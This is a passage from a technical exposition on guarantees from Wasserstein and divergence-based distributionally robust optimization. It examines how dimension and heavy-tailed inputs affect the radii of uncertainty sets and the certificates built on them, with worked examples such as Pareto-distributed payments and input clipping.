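The condition requires the expectation of exp(‖x‖^a) to be finite for some a > 1, where x is the whole data point. It has been described as essentially requiring the tail to decay at an exponential rate, but the exponential distribution fails it. With mean 1, its density is e^(−x), so the expectation is the integral of exp(x^a − x) from 0 to infinity. This integral is infinite for any a > 1 because x^a eventually outgrows x, and changing the units doesn't help. A standard Gaussian meets the condition because the expectation is finite for every a between 1 and 2, although it is infinite at a = 2, where exp(x²) grows faster than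 exp(−x²/2) decays. Bounded inputs always meet the condition. For unbounded inputs it has to be assumed, because no finite sample can show that an expectation is finite.

For data of dimension d other than 2, and for ε up to 1, the assumption gives

Prob( W_1(P, P_N) ≥ ε ) ≤ c₁·exp(−c₂·N·ε^max(d,2))

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d, on a and on the value of the expectation above. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for ε gives a radius that contains P with probability at least 1 − β:

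ε_N = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂·N) )^(1/max(d,2))

This holds once N is large enough to make ε_N at most 1. With d = 10 and c₁ = 1, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence increases the radius by only 9%. But halving the radius takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 1,024 times as many for d = 10 and about 10^236 times as many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback-Leibler ball around P_N cannot contain a continuous P, because every distribution in the ball puts positive mass on each sample point.

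### Failure probabilities under weaker assumptions

*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives the inequality and also covers heavier tails. For W_1, d ≥ 3 and ε ≤ 1, its upper bound on the failure probability is the sum of a dimension-dependent term of the form exp(−c·N·ε^d) and a term that depends on the tail. The table omits constants and, in its last two rows, an arbitrarily small loss in the exponents.

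| Assumption on P | Tail part of the failure probability | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E[exp(γ‖x‖^a)] is finite for some a > 1 and γ > 0 | none | Bounded inputs, Gaussian |
| The same, for some a < 1 | exp(−c·(Nε)^a) | Exponential |
| The moment of order q is finite for some q > 2 | N·(Nε)^(−q) | Log-normal, Pareto with tail index above 2 |

The exponential distribution therefore loses very little by failing Assumption 3.3. Its failure probability still falls almost exponentially in N.

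With only finite moments, the tail part falls polynomially with the number of examples. If q = 3, ten times as many examples reduce it by a factor of 100 at a fixed radius. Under light tails, ten times as many examples raise the exponential factor to its tenth power, which turns 0.01 into 10^(−20). Raising the confidence also requires a larger increase in the radius with finite moments than under light tails. With q = 3, going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the radius that the tail part requires by 50^(1/3) ≈ 3.7.

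If q is 2 or less, this theorem gives no failure probability, but Fournier and Guillin still bound the expected distance. For d ≥ 3 and a finite moment of order q > 1,

E[W_1(P_N, P)] ≤ C·(E‖x‖^q)^(1/q)·( N^(−1/d) + N^(−(q−1)/q) )

except in the borderline case q = d/(d − 1). Markov's inequality turns this into a confidence statement, but at 95% confidence the radius must be 20 times the bound on the expected distance.

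### Dimension against tails

The two terms in the expected distance have different causes. The first, N^(−1/d), comes from the empty space between sample points. By Kantorovich and Rubinstein's theorem, W_1 is at least the difference between the means under P and P_N of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. The distance from an input to the nearest sample point is such a function. Its mean is zero under P_N, and its mean under P is the average distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour in the sample. In high dimensions this average shrinks very slowly as the sample grows (the curse of dimensionality). Fournier and Guillin show that no better rate is possible for a uniform distribution on a cube when d ≥ 3.

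The second term comes from extreme values that the sample has missed. The largest of a million draws from a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5 is typically about 10,000. Roughly one millionth of the mass of P lies beyond that point, and any coupling has to move this mass a distance of the order of 10,000, which adds about 0.01 to the average distance moved.

For N = 1,000,000, the tail term is 0.0001 if q = 3, 0.01 if q = 1.5 and 0.28 if q = 1.1. The second column of the next table gives the dimension term. The third column uses explicit constants from Fournier's *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022) for inputs in a Euclidean ball of diameter 1.

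| Dimension d | N^(−1/d) | Bound on the expected W_1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 3.89 |
| 784 | 0.98 | about 4 |

Two distributions on this ball can be at most 1 apart, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. With a million examples, the bound is vacuous in nine or more dimensions, even though the inputs have no tail. In ten dimensions, it drops below 1 only after about 38 million examples.

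The dimension term is larger whenever q exceeds d/(d − 1), which is 1.11 for d = 10 and 1.0013 for d = 784. Heavy tails are therefore rarely the main obstacle to containing P in high dimensions, but they matter more for data with few columns. With d = 3 and q = 1.5, the two terms add up to 0.02, and Markov's inequality gives a radius of 0.4 at 95% confidence. Under light tails, the radius is about 0.014, again without constants.

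Leaving out the constants somewhat understates the effect of heavy tails. For unbounded inputs in ten dimensions, Fournier's Euclidean bound has an extra factor of about 4 when q = 2.4, 2 when q = 5.2, and 1.25 when q = 21.5.

Convergence may be faster on real data than the table suggests. Fournier notes that if P is concentrated on a surface of lower dimension, the rate can depend on that dimension instead of d. Weed and Bach (2019), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that on compact spaces the rate can also vary with the sample size. Even so, Liu and colleagues attribute about 26 dimensions to CIFAR-10 images, and N^(−1/26) is still 0.59 for a million examples. A certificate that relied on the lower dimension would also require a proof that the images have it.

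All these rates assume that the examples are independent, but ten scans of the same patient, for example, are not. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the expected distance to some kinds of dependent data but leave the failure probabilities for later work.

### Bounding the loss without containing P

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the radius ε_N over-conservative. The ball is larger than necessary to contain P with the stated probability, and the formula for its radius depends on the data only through the sample size. They also observe that the worst-case risk over the ball can exceed the expected loss under P even when P lies outside the ball.

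The radius can be smaller than the one needed for the ball to contain P, because a certificate has to hold only for one classifier, or for the classifiers that training could have produced. A ball that contains P gives a guarantee for every function with a given Lipschitz constant, including a loss that is zero at each sample point and rises between them.

Hoeffding's inequality is enough for a single classifier fixed before anyone looks at the test set. With a million test examples and a loss between 0 and 1, it bounds the sampling error by 0.0012 at 95% confidence, whatever the dimension of the inputs and however heavy their tails.

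Gao proves a similar result for losses that may be unbounded. He assumes that P satisfies a transportation-information inequality, meaning that for some constant τ and every distribution Q,

W_p(Q, P) ≤ √(τ·KL(Q‖P))

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under this condition, a distribution can be far from P in transport distance only if its probabilities are also very different. For p = 1 the condition is equivalent to a finite E_P[exp(a‖x‖²)] for some a > 0. This is stricter than Assumption 3.3, since a density with a tail like exp(−‖x‖^1.5) satisfies the assumption but not Gao's condition.

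For a single loss with Lipschitz constant L, Gao's result is that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

E_P[ℓ] ≤ E_{P_N}[ℓ] + L·√(τt/N)

The input dimension does not appear in Gao's square-root term. If the inputs lie in a region of diameter 1, τ is 2, and the term is 0.0024 for a million examples at 95% confidence. In ten dimensions, the corresponding radius for a ball that contains the source distribution P would be about 0.25, ignoring constants.

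For a classifier trained on the same sample, the bound must again hold for the whole class at once. With k parameters, Gao's radius grows to about √(τ·k·log N/N), and the bound gains a remainder of order 1/N. If both the inputs and the weights lie in regions of diameter 1, a linear classifier with 784 weights then needs a radius of about 0.15 for a million examples. A network with a million parameters needs more than 5, which makes the bound vacuous. "Dimension-free" in this literature refers to the dimension of the inputs, so the bound can still depend on the number of parameters, as Sinha and colleagues' sampling term does. Gao's second method, based on Rademacher complexity, reduces or removes this dependence for some classes, including certain linear and kernel classifiers.

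### What the dimension-free guarantees assume

In 2021 An and Gao, in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, extended this approach to losses made of smooth pieces, again under transportation-information inequalities. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, object that the error terms in both papers vanish only if the radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows. With such a radius, the guarantee eventually stops covering any given shift. Azizian and colleagues remove the error terms and allow a fixed radius, but they require bounded inputs and very smooth losses. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, drop the smoothness requirement, so their results cover ReLU networks.

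*On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) allows unbounded inputs but covers only linear classifiers. In the table, ρ is the radius of the ball around the sample.

| Result | Inputs | Tails | Loss or model | Radius | Shift at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | May be unbounded | Transportation-information inequality; for W_1, finite E[exp(a‖x‖²)] | Lipschitz for W_1, smooth for W_2 | Order N^(−1/2), with a remainder of order 1/N | Not covered |
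| An and Gao | Bounded, as Azizian and colleagues describe it | Transportation-information inequality | Lipschitz, or smooth in pieces | Must shrink with N | Not covered |
| Azizian and colleagues | Compact and convex | None, because inputs are bounded | Bounded and twice differentiable, with bounded Lipschitz derivatives | From order N^(−1/2) up to about half the critical radius | Covered |
| Le and Malick | Compact | None, because inputs are bounded | Continuous, including ReLU networks | Above α/√N, in units of transport cost | Covered, for ρ up to about a quarter of the critical radius |
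| Wu and colleagues | May be unbounded; labels fixed | E[exp(‖x‖^a)] finite for some a > p | Linear classifiers, with weights bounded and kept away from zero | Order N^(−1/2) for one classifier and W_1 | Not stated, but follows if the radius grows by the size of the shift |

The N^(−1/2) rate in Le and Malick's row is for the transport cost. If that cost is the squared distance, the distance is of order N^(−1/4), which for a million examples is 0.03 rather than 0.001. For smooth losses, Azizian and colleagues get the N^(−1/2) rate for the distance itself.

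The critical radius is the radius at which the robust problem stops depending on the data. At that radius, for at least one classifier in the class, the adversary can move all the mass to inputs where the loss is largest, so the worst-case risk equals the maximum loss. For a ramp loss and a W_1 ball, the critical radius is at most the average distance from an example to the nearest mistake. That distance is 0.55 in the ten-point example, so Le and Malick's guarantee covers test-time shifts only for radii up to about 0.14. For the CIFAR-100 network that Le and colleagues attacked, the average distance was at most about 8/255, so the limit is at most about 2/255.

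Neither theorem gives engineers a number they can readily compute. Le and Malick's constant α includes a lower limit on the dual multiplier γ. That limit depends on the unknown P, and they estimate it only for linear and logistic regression. The constant is also large, at least 48 times the maximum loss times an integral that measures the complexity of the class and grows like the square root of the number of parameters. If the maximum loss is 1 and the integral equals that square root, a network with a million parameters has an α of at least 48,000, and bringing α/√N below 1 would take over two billion examples. Both results are more useful as evidence about how the radius should scale than for certifying large networks.

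### Why linear classifiers escape the curse

Wu and colleagues' proof reduces the problem to one dimension, which is possible because the classifiers are linear. With fixed labels, a W_p ball of radius ρ around the data becomes exactly a W_p ball of radius ρ·‖w‖ around the distribution of the scores y·(w·x), with ‖w‖ measured in the dual norm. The ball therefore only has to contain P after this projection, and Fournier and Guillin's W_1 rate in one dimension is N^(−1/2). Because the proof compares whole distributions of scores, it covers any risk measure that depends only on the distribution, such as conditional value-at-risk. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had proved the same rate in 2019 for expected losses and W_1 balls.

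The argument is sound for W_1. In their 2022 preprint, Wu and colleagues claim the same N^(−1/2) radius for W_p with p > 1, but they mistake Fournier and Guillin's bound on the p-th power of the distance for a bound on the distance itself. Correcting this gives a radius of order N^(−1/(2p)).

A source with half its mass at 0 and half at 1 shows how W_1 and W_2 differ. In a sample of 10,000, the share at 1 typically differs from one half by about 0.004. That much mass must move a distance of 1, so W_1 is 0.004 and W_2 is √0.004 ≈ 0.063. With a million examples, W_1 falls tenfold to 0.0004, but W_2 falls only to 0.02. A W_2 ball with a radius of order N^(−1/2) would therefore usually not contain this source, although the worst-case risk over the ball may still be high enough to bound the source risk for a particular loss.

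Covering all weight vectors at once multiplies the radius by a further factor of about √(n·log N), where n is the number of weights. For a linear classifier, n equals the input dimension, so the radius again depends on the dimension, but only through its square root.

### Splitting the radius

Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so

W_1(P_N, Q) ≤ W_1(P_N, P) + W_1(P, Q)

If the source distribution P lies within ε_N of the sample P_N and the shift from P to Q is at most r, a ball around P_N needs a radius of ε_N + r to guarantee that it contains Q. A ball of radius ρ is therefore guaranteed to cover shifts only up to ρ − ε_N. If ρ equals ε_N, the ball contains P but isn't guaranteed to cover any shift away from it.

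The split can determine whether a certificate is useful. For example, under the capped hinge loss with L = 5, a shift of 0.02 adds 0.10 to a measured loss of 0.12. The table uses a million examples, and its first two rows omit the constants in ε_N.

| How the sampling error is handled | Allowance for sampling | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Ball contains P, d = 3 | 5·0.01 = 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Ball contains P, d = 10 | 5·0.25 = 1.26 | 1.48, vacuous |
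| Fixed classifier, separate test set, any d | 0.001 | 0.22 |

In the last row, Hoeffding's inequality first bounds the expected loss under P, and the Lipschitz bound then applies to a ball around P. The whole radius is available for the shift, and L doesn't multiply the sampling error. This is clearly the better method when engineers can set aside a test set and cap the loss. Adding L·r to Gao's bound for a class of classifiers likewise extends his guarantee to a shift of size r.

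Azizian and colleagues split the radius differently, because they bound the worst-case risk as a whole. With ρ_N for the part that sampling uses up, their ball of radius ρ covers every Q for which

W_2(P, Q)² ≤ ρ·(ρ − ρ_N)

With ρ = 0.1 and ρ_N = 0.02, this allows a shift of 0.089, slightly more than the 0.08 that subtraction would give. The W_2 used here has a factor of ½ inside the square root, so 0.089 is 0.126 in the usual units. Le and Malick subtract in units of transport cost and cover shifts up to ρ − α/√N.

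In practice, many researchers choose the radius by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that works best on held-out data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend this, or bootstrapping, over their own formula. It can produce a good classifier, but the held-out data also come from P, so the radius is chosen for how well it protects against sampling error, and no part of it is known to cover a shift away from P.

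## What heavy-tailed inputs break and what they leave intact

The Lipschitz inequality holds for heavy-tailed inputs, however extreme, if the loss has a finite mean under P and Q lies at a finite W_1 distance from P. But heavy tails can cause problems with the numbers that engineers put into it. A modest change in distribution can produce an infinite W_1 distance, the measured loss can be far from the expected loss, and a radius calculated for 95% confidence can fail in most samples.

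### A payment stream with a Pareto tail

Suppose payment amounts follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5, so the share of payments above x is x^(−1.5). The mean is 3 and the variance is infinite. All the payments are legitimate, but a classifier flags every amount above 10 as fraud. Its error rate is therefore 10^(−1.5), or 3.16%.

No W_2 ball of finite radius around a sample contains this source, P. The W_2 distance from P to a point mass at 0 is the square root of E[x²], which is infinite. Every sample distribution is a finite distance from that point mass, so by the triangle inequality it is infinitely far from P.

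A W_2 ball around P itself still covers some shifts, such as adding 0.02 to every payment, which moves P by a W_2 distance of 0.02. But raising every payment by 10%, as inflation might, gives a W_2 distance of 0.1·√E[x²], which is infinite. The W_1 distance for the same change is 0.1·3 = 0.3.

Changing the tail index is more serious. With an index of 1.2, every quantile is higher, so the W_1 distance is the difference between the means, 6 − 3 = 3. With an index of 1, the mean is infinite and so is the distance. The table compares these changes with the classifier's actual error rate. The two certificate columns give the exact worst-case error, with labels fixed, over a ball around P just large enough to include the changed distribution.

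| Change | Actual error rate | W_1 distance | W_1 certificate | Hellinger distance | Hellinger certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16% | 0 | 3.16% | 0 | 3.16% |
| All payments up 10% | 3.65% | 0.3 | 11.1% | 0.26 | 27.5% |
| Tail index 1.2 | 6.3% | 3 | 47% | 0.08 | 8.2% |
| Tail index 1 | 10% | infinite | 100% | 0.14 | 13.8% |

The W_2 distance is infinite for all three changes. Changing the index to 1 puts the distribution outside every Wasserstein ball of order 1 or higher, whether the ball is centred on P or on a sample. A change in tail weight can therefore fall outside a certificate's coverage, however large the radius.

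The problem lies with W_1, since the classifier still performs fairly well. The total variation distance between the Pareto distributions with indices 1.5 and 1 is 0.148, so no classifier's error rate can differ by more than 14.8 percentage points between them if labels are fixed. W_1 is infinite because it grows with how far the largest payments move, even though the classifier gives the same output for a payment of a thousand as for one of a billion.

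Hellinger distance handles the change of tail index much better but gives a looser bound for inflation. A χ² ball would also cover an index of 1, where the divergence is 0.33, but the divergence is infinite at an index of 0.75 or less.

### Estimating the mean loss

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin of error for the error rate, the ramp loss or any other capped loss whether the inputs are heavy-tailed, like Pareto-distributed payments, or bounded, like pixel values.

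The hinge loss and cross-entropy can be heavy-tailed when the inputs are. Deo (2025) proves in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* that if inputs have tail index α and the loss grows like the size of the input to the power k in every direction, the loss has tail index α/k. If the inputs have a tail index of 1.5, a loss that grows linearly has the same index. A squared loss has an index of 0.75, so its expected value is infinite and no finite bound on it can be certified.

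The condition "in every direction" matters for classifiers because the hinge loss is flat for inputs classified correctly by a wide margin. The loss has a light tail if all the extreme inputs are classified this way, but it becomes heavy-tailed when extreme inputs are misclassified. Engineers therefore need to examine the tails of both the loss and the inputs.

When a non-negative loss is heavy-tailed, the probability that the sample mean overestimates the true mean by a fixed amount falls polynomially with the sample size N, because a single enormous observation can cause the error. The probability that it underestimates the true mean by a fixed amount falls exponentially, because many observations must be low together. Van Parys and Zwart (2025) set out these standard results in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*.

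For 1,000 draws from the Pareto distribution above, the sample mean has about a 3% chance of exceeding the true mean by at least 1, and less than a one in a hundred billion chance of falling short by at least 1. Only a shortfall makes a certificate too low, so heavy tails are less dangerous here than they first appear.

Small shortfalls are still common. In large samples from this distribution, the sample mean is below the true mean two thirds of the time, typically by an amount of order N^(−1/3). The exponential rate also depends on the unknown source distribution. For example, if a loss is a million with probability one in a million and zero otherwise, its mean is 1, but 99.9% of samples of 1,000 examples have a mean of exactly 0. No finite allowance for sampling error covers all unbounded losses, so engineers must assume some limit on the tail.

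For quantities where higher is better, such as revenue, the common error, overestimating the mean, is also the dangerous one. Van Parys and Zwart show that a W_1 ball of radius r doesn't prevent it. The ball's worst-case mean is at most r below the sample mean, so one huge observation can still push the estimate above the true value. For any fixed r, the probability of this failure falls only polynomially with sample size.

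### When 95% confidence is wrong

Many guarantees still assume light tails. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) repeats the standard condition and radius for W_1. For a ball of order p, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) assumes that exp(‖z‖^a) has a finite mean for some a greater than p. Both conditions exclude the Pareto payments.

Suppose someone uses the standard radius on a million such payments, with both unknown constants set to 1. At 95% confidence the formula gives √(log 20/N) ≈ 0.0017. In one dimension, W_1 is at least 2/√m, the area under the tail of P beyond the largest observation m. The largest of a million payments is typically about 10,000, so this area alone is about 0.02. The 95% ball can contain the source only if the sample includes a payment above 1.3 million, which happens in fewer than 0.1% of samples.

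The certificate itself can also fail. If the classifier's hinge loss on these payments is 1 + x, then L is 1 and the certificate for the source is the measured loss plus 0.0017, which is below the true expected loss in about 65% of samples. The earlier Hoeffding allowance of 0.0012 still holds if the loss is capped at 1 and the classifier is fixed in advance.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for losses with sub-Weibull tails, which fall at least as fast as exp(−x^k) for some positive k, up to constants. This class includes the exponential distribution and some heavier-tailed ones, but not the log-normal or Pareto.

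The concentration theorem of the previous section gave a failure probability only for sources with a finite moment of order above 2. Dedecker and Merlevède (2018), in *Behavior of the empirical Wasserstein distance in R^d under moment conditions*, cover heavier tails. They need only a weak moment, meaning that the share of mass beyond t is at most a constant times t^(−q). A Pareto distribution with index 1.5 satisfies this for q = 1.5, although its ordinary moment of that order is infinite. In one or two dimensions, their result for such a tail is

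Prob( W_1(P_N, P) > ε ) ≤ C/(ε^1.5·√N)

At a fixed confidence level, the radius falls like N^(−1/3), so making it ten times smaller requires a thousand times as many examples. This rate is exact in one dimension. Dedecker and Merlevède cite a theorem of del Barrio and colleagues that, for q between 1 and 2, N^((q−1)/q)·W_1 stays bounded in probability if and only if the weak moment of order q is finite.

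Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% also multiplies the radius in this bound by 50^(2/3) ≈ 13.6. Under light tails in one dimension, with the constant c₁ set to 1, the same change increases the radius by about 50%.

### Arbitrarily slow convergence

As the tail index approaches 1, the exponent (q − 1)/q approaches zero. A finite mean is still enough for P_N to converge to P in W_1 (Pflug and Pohl, 2017, *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*), but it doesn't guarantee any particular rate.

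Dedecker and Merlevède give a case where the mean is barely finite. If the share of mass beyond t is at most a constant times 1/(t·log²t), the expected W_1 distance is at most of order 1/log N. For a tail of exactly this form, the area under the tail beyond the largest observation m is 1/log m, and W_1 is at least that large.

| Sample size | Typical largest observation | Area beyond it |
|---|---|---|
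| 1,000 | 60 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 2,200,000,000 | 0.05 |

A trillion examples still leave a distance of at least 0.05. The distance shrinks even more slowly for sources whose means are closer to diverging. For any sequence that decreases to zero, however slowly, some source with a finite mean has an unseen tail that shrinks more slowly.

Van Parys and Zwart trace this warning to Pflug and Wozabal, who introduced Wasserstein uncertainty sets in 2007. Pflug and Wozabal noted that a ball meant to contain P may shrink arbitrarily slowly if the tails are heavy enough. They relied on a result from Kersting's *Die Geschwindigkeit der Glivenko-Cantelli-Konvergenz gemessen in der Prohorov-Metrik* (1978). Kersting's title refers to a different distance, the Prokhorov metric, which is the smallest ε for which some coupling moves at most a share ε of the mass farther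 than ε. By Markov's inequality, the square of this metric never exceeds W_1, so arbitrarily slow convergence in it implies the same for W_1.

Choosing a radius therefore requires a numerical bound on a higher moment or on the tail itself, in addition to the sample size. Knowing that the mean is finite is not enough.

### Which moments divergence sets need

Replacing Wasserstein distance with a divergence removes the problem of infinitely distant payments, but it adds conditions on the loss. For the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, every t > 0 gives a bound:

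E_Q[ℓ] ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(t·ℓ)] )/t

Unless the loss has a finite exponential moment for some t, the bound and the worst-case risk are infinite at every positive radius. For the Pareto payments, the KL divergence from the index-1.5 source to the index-1 distribution is 0.095. Because KL is convex, mixing 1% of the index-1 distribution into the source gives a divergence below 0.001, yet the mixture has an infinite mean. The uncapped hinge loss of 1 + x therefore has infinite worst-case risk over a ball of radius 0.001. With a smaller radius, the adversary has to mix in a smaller share, but the risk is still infinite.

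Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, prove that every KL ball around a log-normal distribution also contains distributions with infinite means, although all moments of the log-normal are finite. Under mild conditions, a distribution has a finite KL divergence from a continuous source exactly when the source's negative log density has a finite mean under that distribution. For a log-normal source, the negative log density grows only like log²x, so a distribution can meet this condition and still have an infinite mean. Mixing a small enough share of such a distribution into the source keeps the divergence below any chosen radius, but the mixture's mean is still infinite.

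The χ² divergence penalises large probability ratios more heavily, so its ball contains fewer extreme distributions. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound shows that the worst-case risk is finite when the loss has finite variance. Kruse et al. and Deo cover a family of power divergences, where the penalty grows like the probability ratio to the power p and χ² corresponds to p = 2. A ball around a source with tail index γ contains distributions with every tail index above γ·(p − 1)/p. A χ² ball around a source with index 3 therefore contains distributions with indices just above 1.5, and one around a source with index 1.5 contains distributions with indices below 1, which have infinite means.

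| Uncertainty set around P | What an unbounded loss needs | Pareto losses with a finite worst case |
|---|---|---|
| W_1, with finite L | Finite mean | Index above 1 |
| χ² | Finite variance | Index above 2 |
| Power divergence of order p > 1 | Finite moment of order p/(p − 1) | Index above p/(p − 1) |
| KL | Finite exponential moment | None |
| Hellinger or total variation | No moment is enough | None |

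The last row follows because these two distances let the adversary place a small share of the mass anywhere. Reversing the order of the KL divergence has the same effect. Van Parys and Zwart measure the divergence from the sample to the alternative distribution, so the alternative can place a share 1 − e^(−r) of its mass at a point outside the sample. Their worst case remains finite because they seek the lowest mean of a non-negative reward. It would be infinite if they sought an upper limit on an unbounded loss.

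None of these conditions applies to a capped loss, whose worst-case risk can't exceed the cap.

Of the two main divergences, KL gives an infinite worst case for log-normal losses, while a χ² ball contains slightly heavier log-normal distributions but no power laws. Kruse and colleagues object that excluding power laws rules out a plausible error, because a limited sample is rarely enough to distinguish a log-normal tail from a power law.

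These infinities don't appear in the computed results if the ball is centred on a sample. KL and χ² balls in the usual order only reweight the observed examples, so the computed worst case is at most the largest observed loss. A result that keeps growing with more data is the warning sign. For example, the sample variance of a Pareto variable with index 1.5 grows roughly like N^(1/3), so going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies the χ² allowance √(χ²·V) by about 3 at the same radius.

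### How conservative the sets become

Some applications need an upper bound on the conditional value-at-risk, here the average loss over the worst fraction β of cases. Deo uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of rare large observations, to work out how fast the worst case over each set grows as β shrinks.

For a W_p ball around P, the adversary raises this average most by shifting the top share β of the losses upwards by r/β^(1/p). Moving a share β that far uses the whole budget. The worst case is therefore

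conditional value-at-risk under P + r/β^(1/p)

The table applies this formula to a W_1 ball of radius 0.1 with β = 0.001, where the shift is 100. The last column gives Deo's limiting result for a χ² ball.

| Loss distribution | Average of the worst 0.1% | Worst case over the W_1 ball | Worst case over a χ² ball as β shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.9 | 107.9 | Twice the true value |
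| Pareto, index 3 | 15 | 115 | Grows like β^(−2/3) instead of β^(−1/3) |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 300 | 400 | Infinite |

The W_1 ball inflates the lightest tail most in relative terms, by a factor of 14, and the heaviest by only a third. The shift depends only on r and β, so it is small compared with losses that are already huge. The χ² ball instead inflates heavier tails more. Neither ball is more cautious in general, so the choice should depend on the tail of the loss.

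Deo checked the χ² result numerically with a source of tail index 3 and a radius of 0.1. At β = 0.01, the worst case over a ball with the correct tail at its centre was 1.9 times the true value. When the χ² ball was instead centred on a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the source, the worst case was only 0.3 times the true value. This is an unsafe underestimate, because the ball's caution was not enough to offset the error from the poor centre.

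Samples have the same weakness. Deo drew 500 losses from a heavy-tailed distribution contaminated with 10% log-normal values, and computed the worst case over a W_1 ball of radius 0.05 around them. This worst case reached the true conditional value-at-risk in only 60% to 70% of 100 repetitions. The r/β term makes the worst case extremely conservative when β is small enough, but at the levels tested the term was often too small to make up for the extreme losses missing from the sample.

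### Where heavy tails occur

Images and texts of limited length satisfy the light-tail assumption automatically. A continuous network maps a bounded set of images to bounded internal activations, so these can't have truly heavy tails either.

Bounded activations can still be very uneven. The normalising step in a transformer limits a vector of 768 coordinates to a length of about 27.7, before any learned rescaling. Each coordinate has size 1 if the length is spread evenly, but a single coordinate can take up almost all of it.

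Word frequencies are closer to a power law. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the most common word would make up 9% of a text and be 25,000 times as frequent as the word in the middle of the ranking. This skew matters for classifiers that use raw word counts over large collections, but much less for those that look up each word in a fixed table of vectors.

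Transaction amounts, insurance claims and network traffic have no such natural limits. Network engineers often model file sizes with Pareto tails of index between 1 and 2, which have a finite mean and infinite variance. Kruse and colleagues say log-normal models are standard for losses in insurance and banking regulation. They also use a Weibull distribution with shape 0.40, which other researchers had fitted to solar-flare data. Under these log-normal and Weibull models, the variance and every W_p distance to a sample are finite, but the light-tail assumption fails and KL balls give an infinite worst case for losses that grow linearly.

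Deo tested for power-law tails in Danish fire-insurance claims from 1980 to 1990 and in the losses of a hypothetical insurer, computed by combining about 20 years of daily returns on 48 American industry portfolios. The test rejected a tail index of 8 or more in all 30 windows of 200 fire claims, and an index of 6 or more in all 30 windows of 150 trading days.

These results are evidence against light tails, but a sample of this size can hardly establish whether the variance is finite, which depends on whether the tail index is above 2. The standard error of the Hill estimator, the usual estimate of the tail index, is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of extreme observations used. With the largest 20 of 200 claims and an estimated index of 2, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9. A χ² certificate for an uncapped loss that grows linearly would be infinite if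 the index were 1.1 and finite if it were 2.9.

Real payments have an upper limit, if only because payment systems reject larger ones. The limit makes every moment finite, but not necessarily small. If the Pareto payments are capped at a million, a 10% rise is a shift of 0.3 in W_1 and 6.3 in W_2. The light-tail assumption also becomes true, but the constants in its radius depend on the mean of exp(x^a), which is huge because x^a is more than a million at the cap. Measuring payments in millions keeps that mean small, but the radius is then also in millions, and converting it back to the original units multiplies it by a million.

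## Certificates adapted to heavy tails

The simplest way to adapt a certificate to heavy tails is to clip extreme inputs before they reach the classifier. Other methods instead change the uncertainty set, the quantity that the certificate bounds, or the estimate of the mean loss.

### Clipping the inputs

For a chosen radius R, let Π(x) be the point nearest to x in the Euclidean ball of radius R around the origin. This projection leaves inputs inside the ball unchanged and scales inputs outside it down to length R. The classifier then applies its usual rule to Π(x).

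Clipping never increases the distance between two inputs. Because the ball is convex, every point z in it satisfies ⟨x − Π(x), z − Π(x)⟩ ≤ 0. Taking z = Π(x′), and adding the same inequality with x and x′ exchanged, gives

‖Π(x) − Π(x′)‖² ≤ ⟨x − x′, Π(x) − Π(x′)⟩ ≤ ‖x − x′‖·‖Π(x) − Π(x′)‖

Dividing by ‖Π(x) − Π(x′)‖ shows that Π has Lipschitz constant 1. So if the loss has Lipschitz constant L inside the ball, the clipped classifier's loss has constant at most L everywhere. Clipping therefore lets us use constants that hold only on a bounded region, such as those for attention, even when inputs are unbounded. For each label, the clipped classifier's loss is also at most its value at the origin plus L·R, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Two clipped distributions with the same class proportions are at most 2R apart in every Wasserstein distance, and clipping never moves them farther apart.

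In the Pareto payment example, the classifier flags amounts above 10, so clipping at 100 or at 20 changes none of its predictions. The table compares the earlier W_1 certificates with those for clipped payments, where clipping applies to both distributions.

| Change | Actual error rate | No clipping | Clipped at 100 | Clipped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments up 10% | 3.65% | 11.1% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
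| Tail index 1.2 | 6.3% | 47% | 25% | 17% |
| Tail index 1 | 10% | 100% | 45% | 28% |

However, clipping prevents the classifier from distinguishing inputs that clip to the same point. After clipping at 100, it treats payments of 150 and 150,000 identically. The certificate also applies only to the clipped classifier. To cover the original one, engineers must add the share of shifted inputs outside the ball, where the two classifiers can disagree. With a tail index of 1 and R = 100, that share is 1%.

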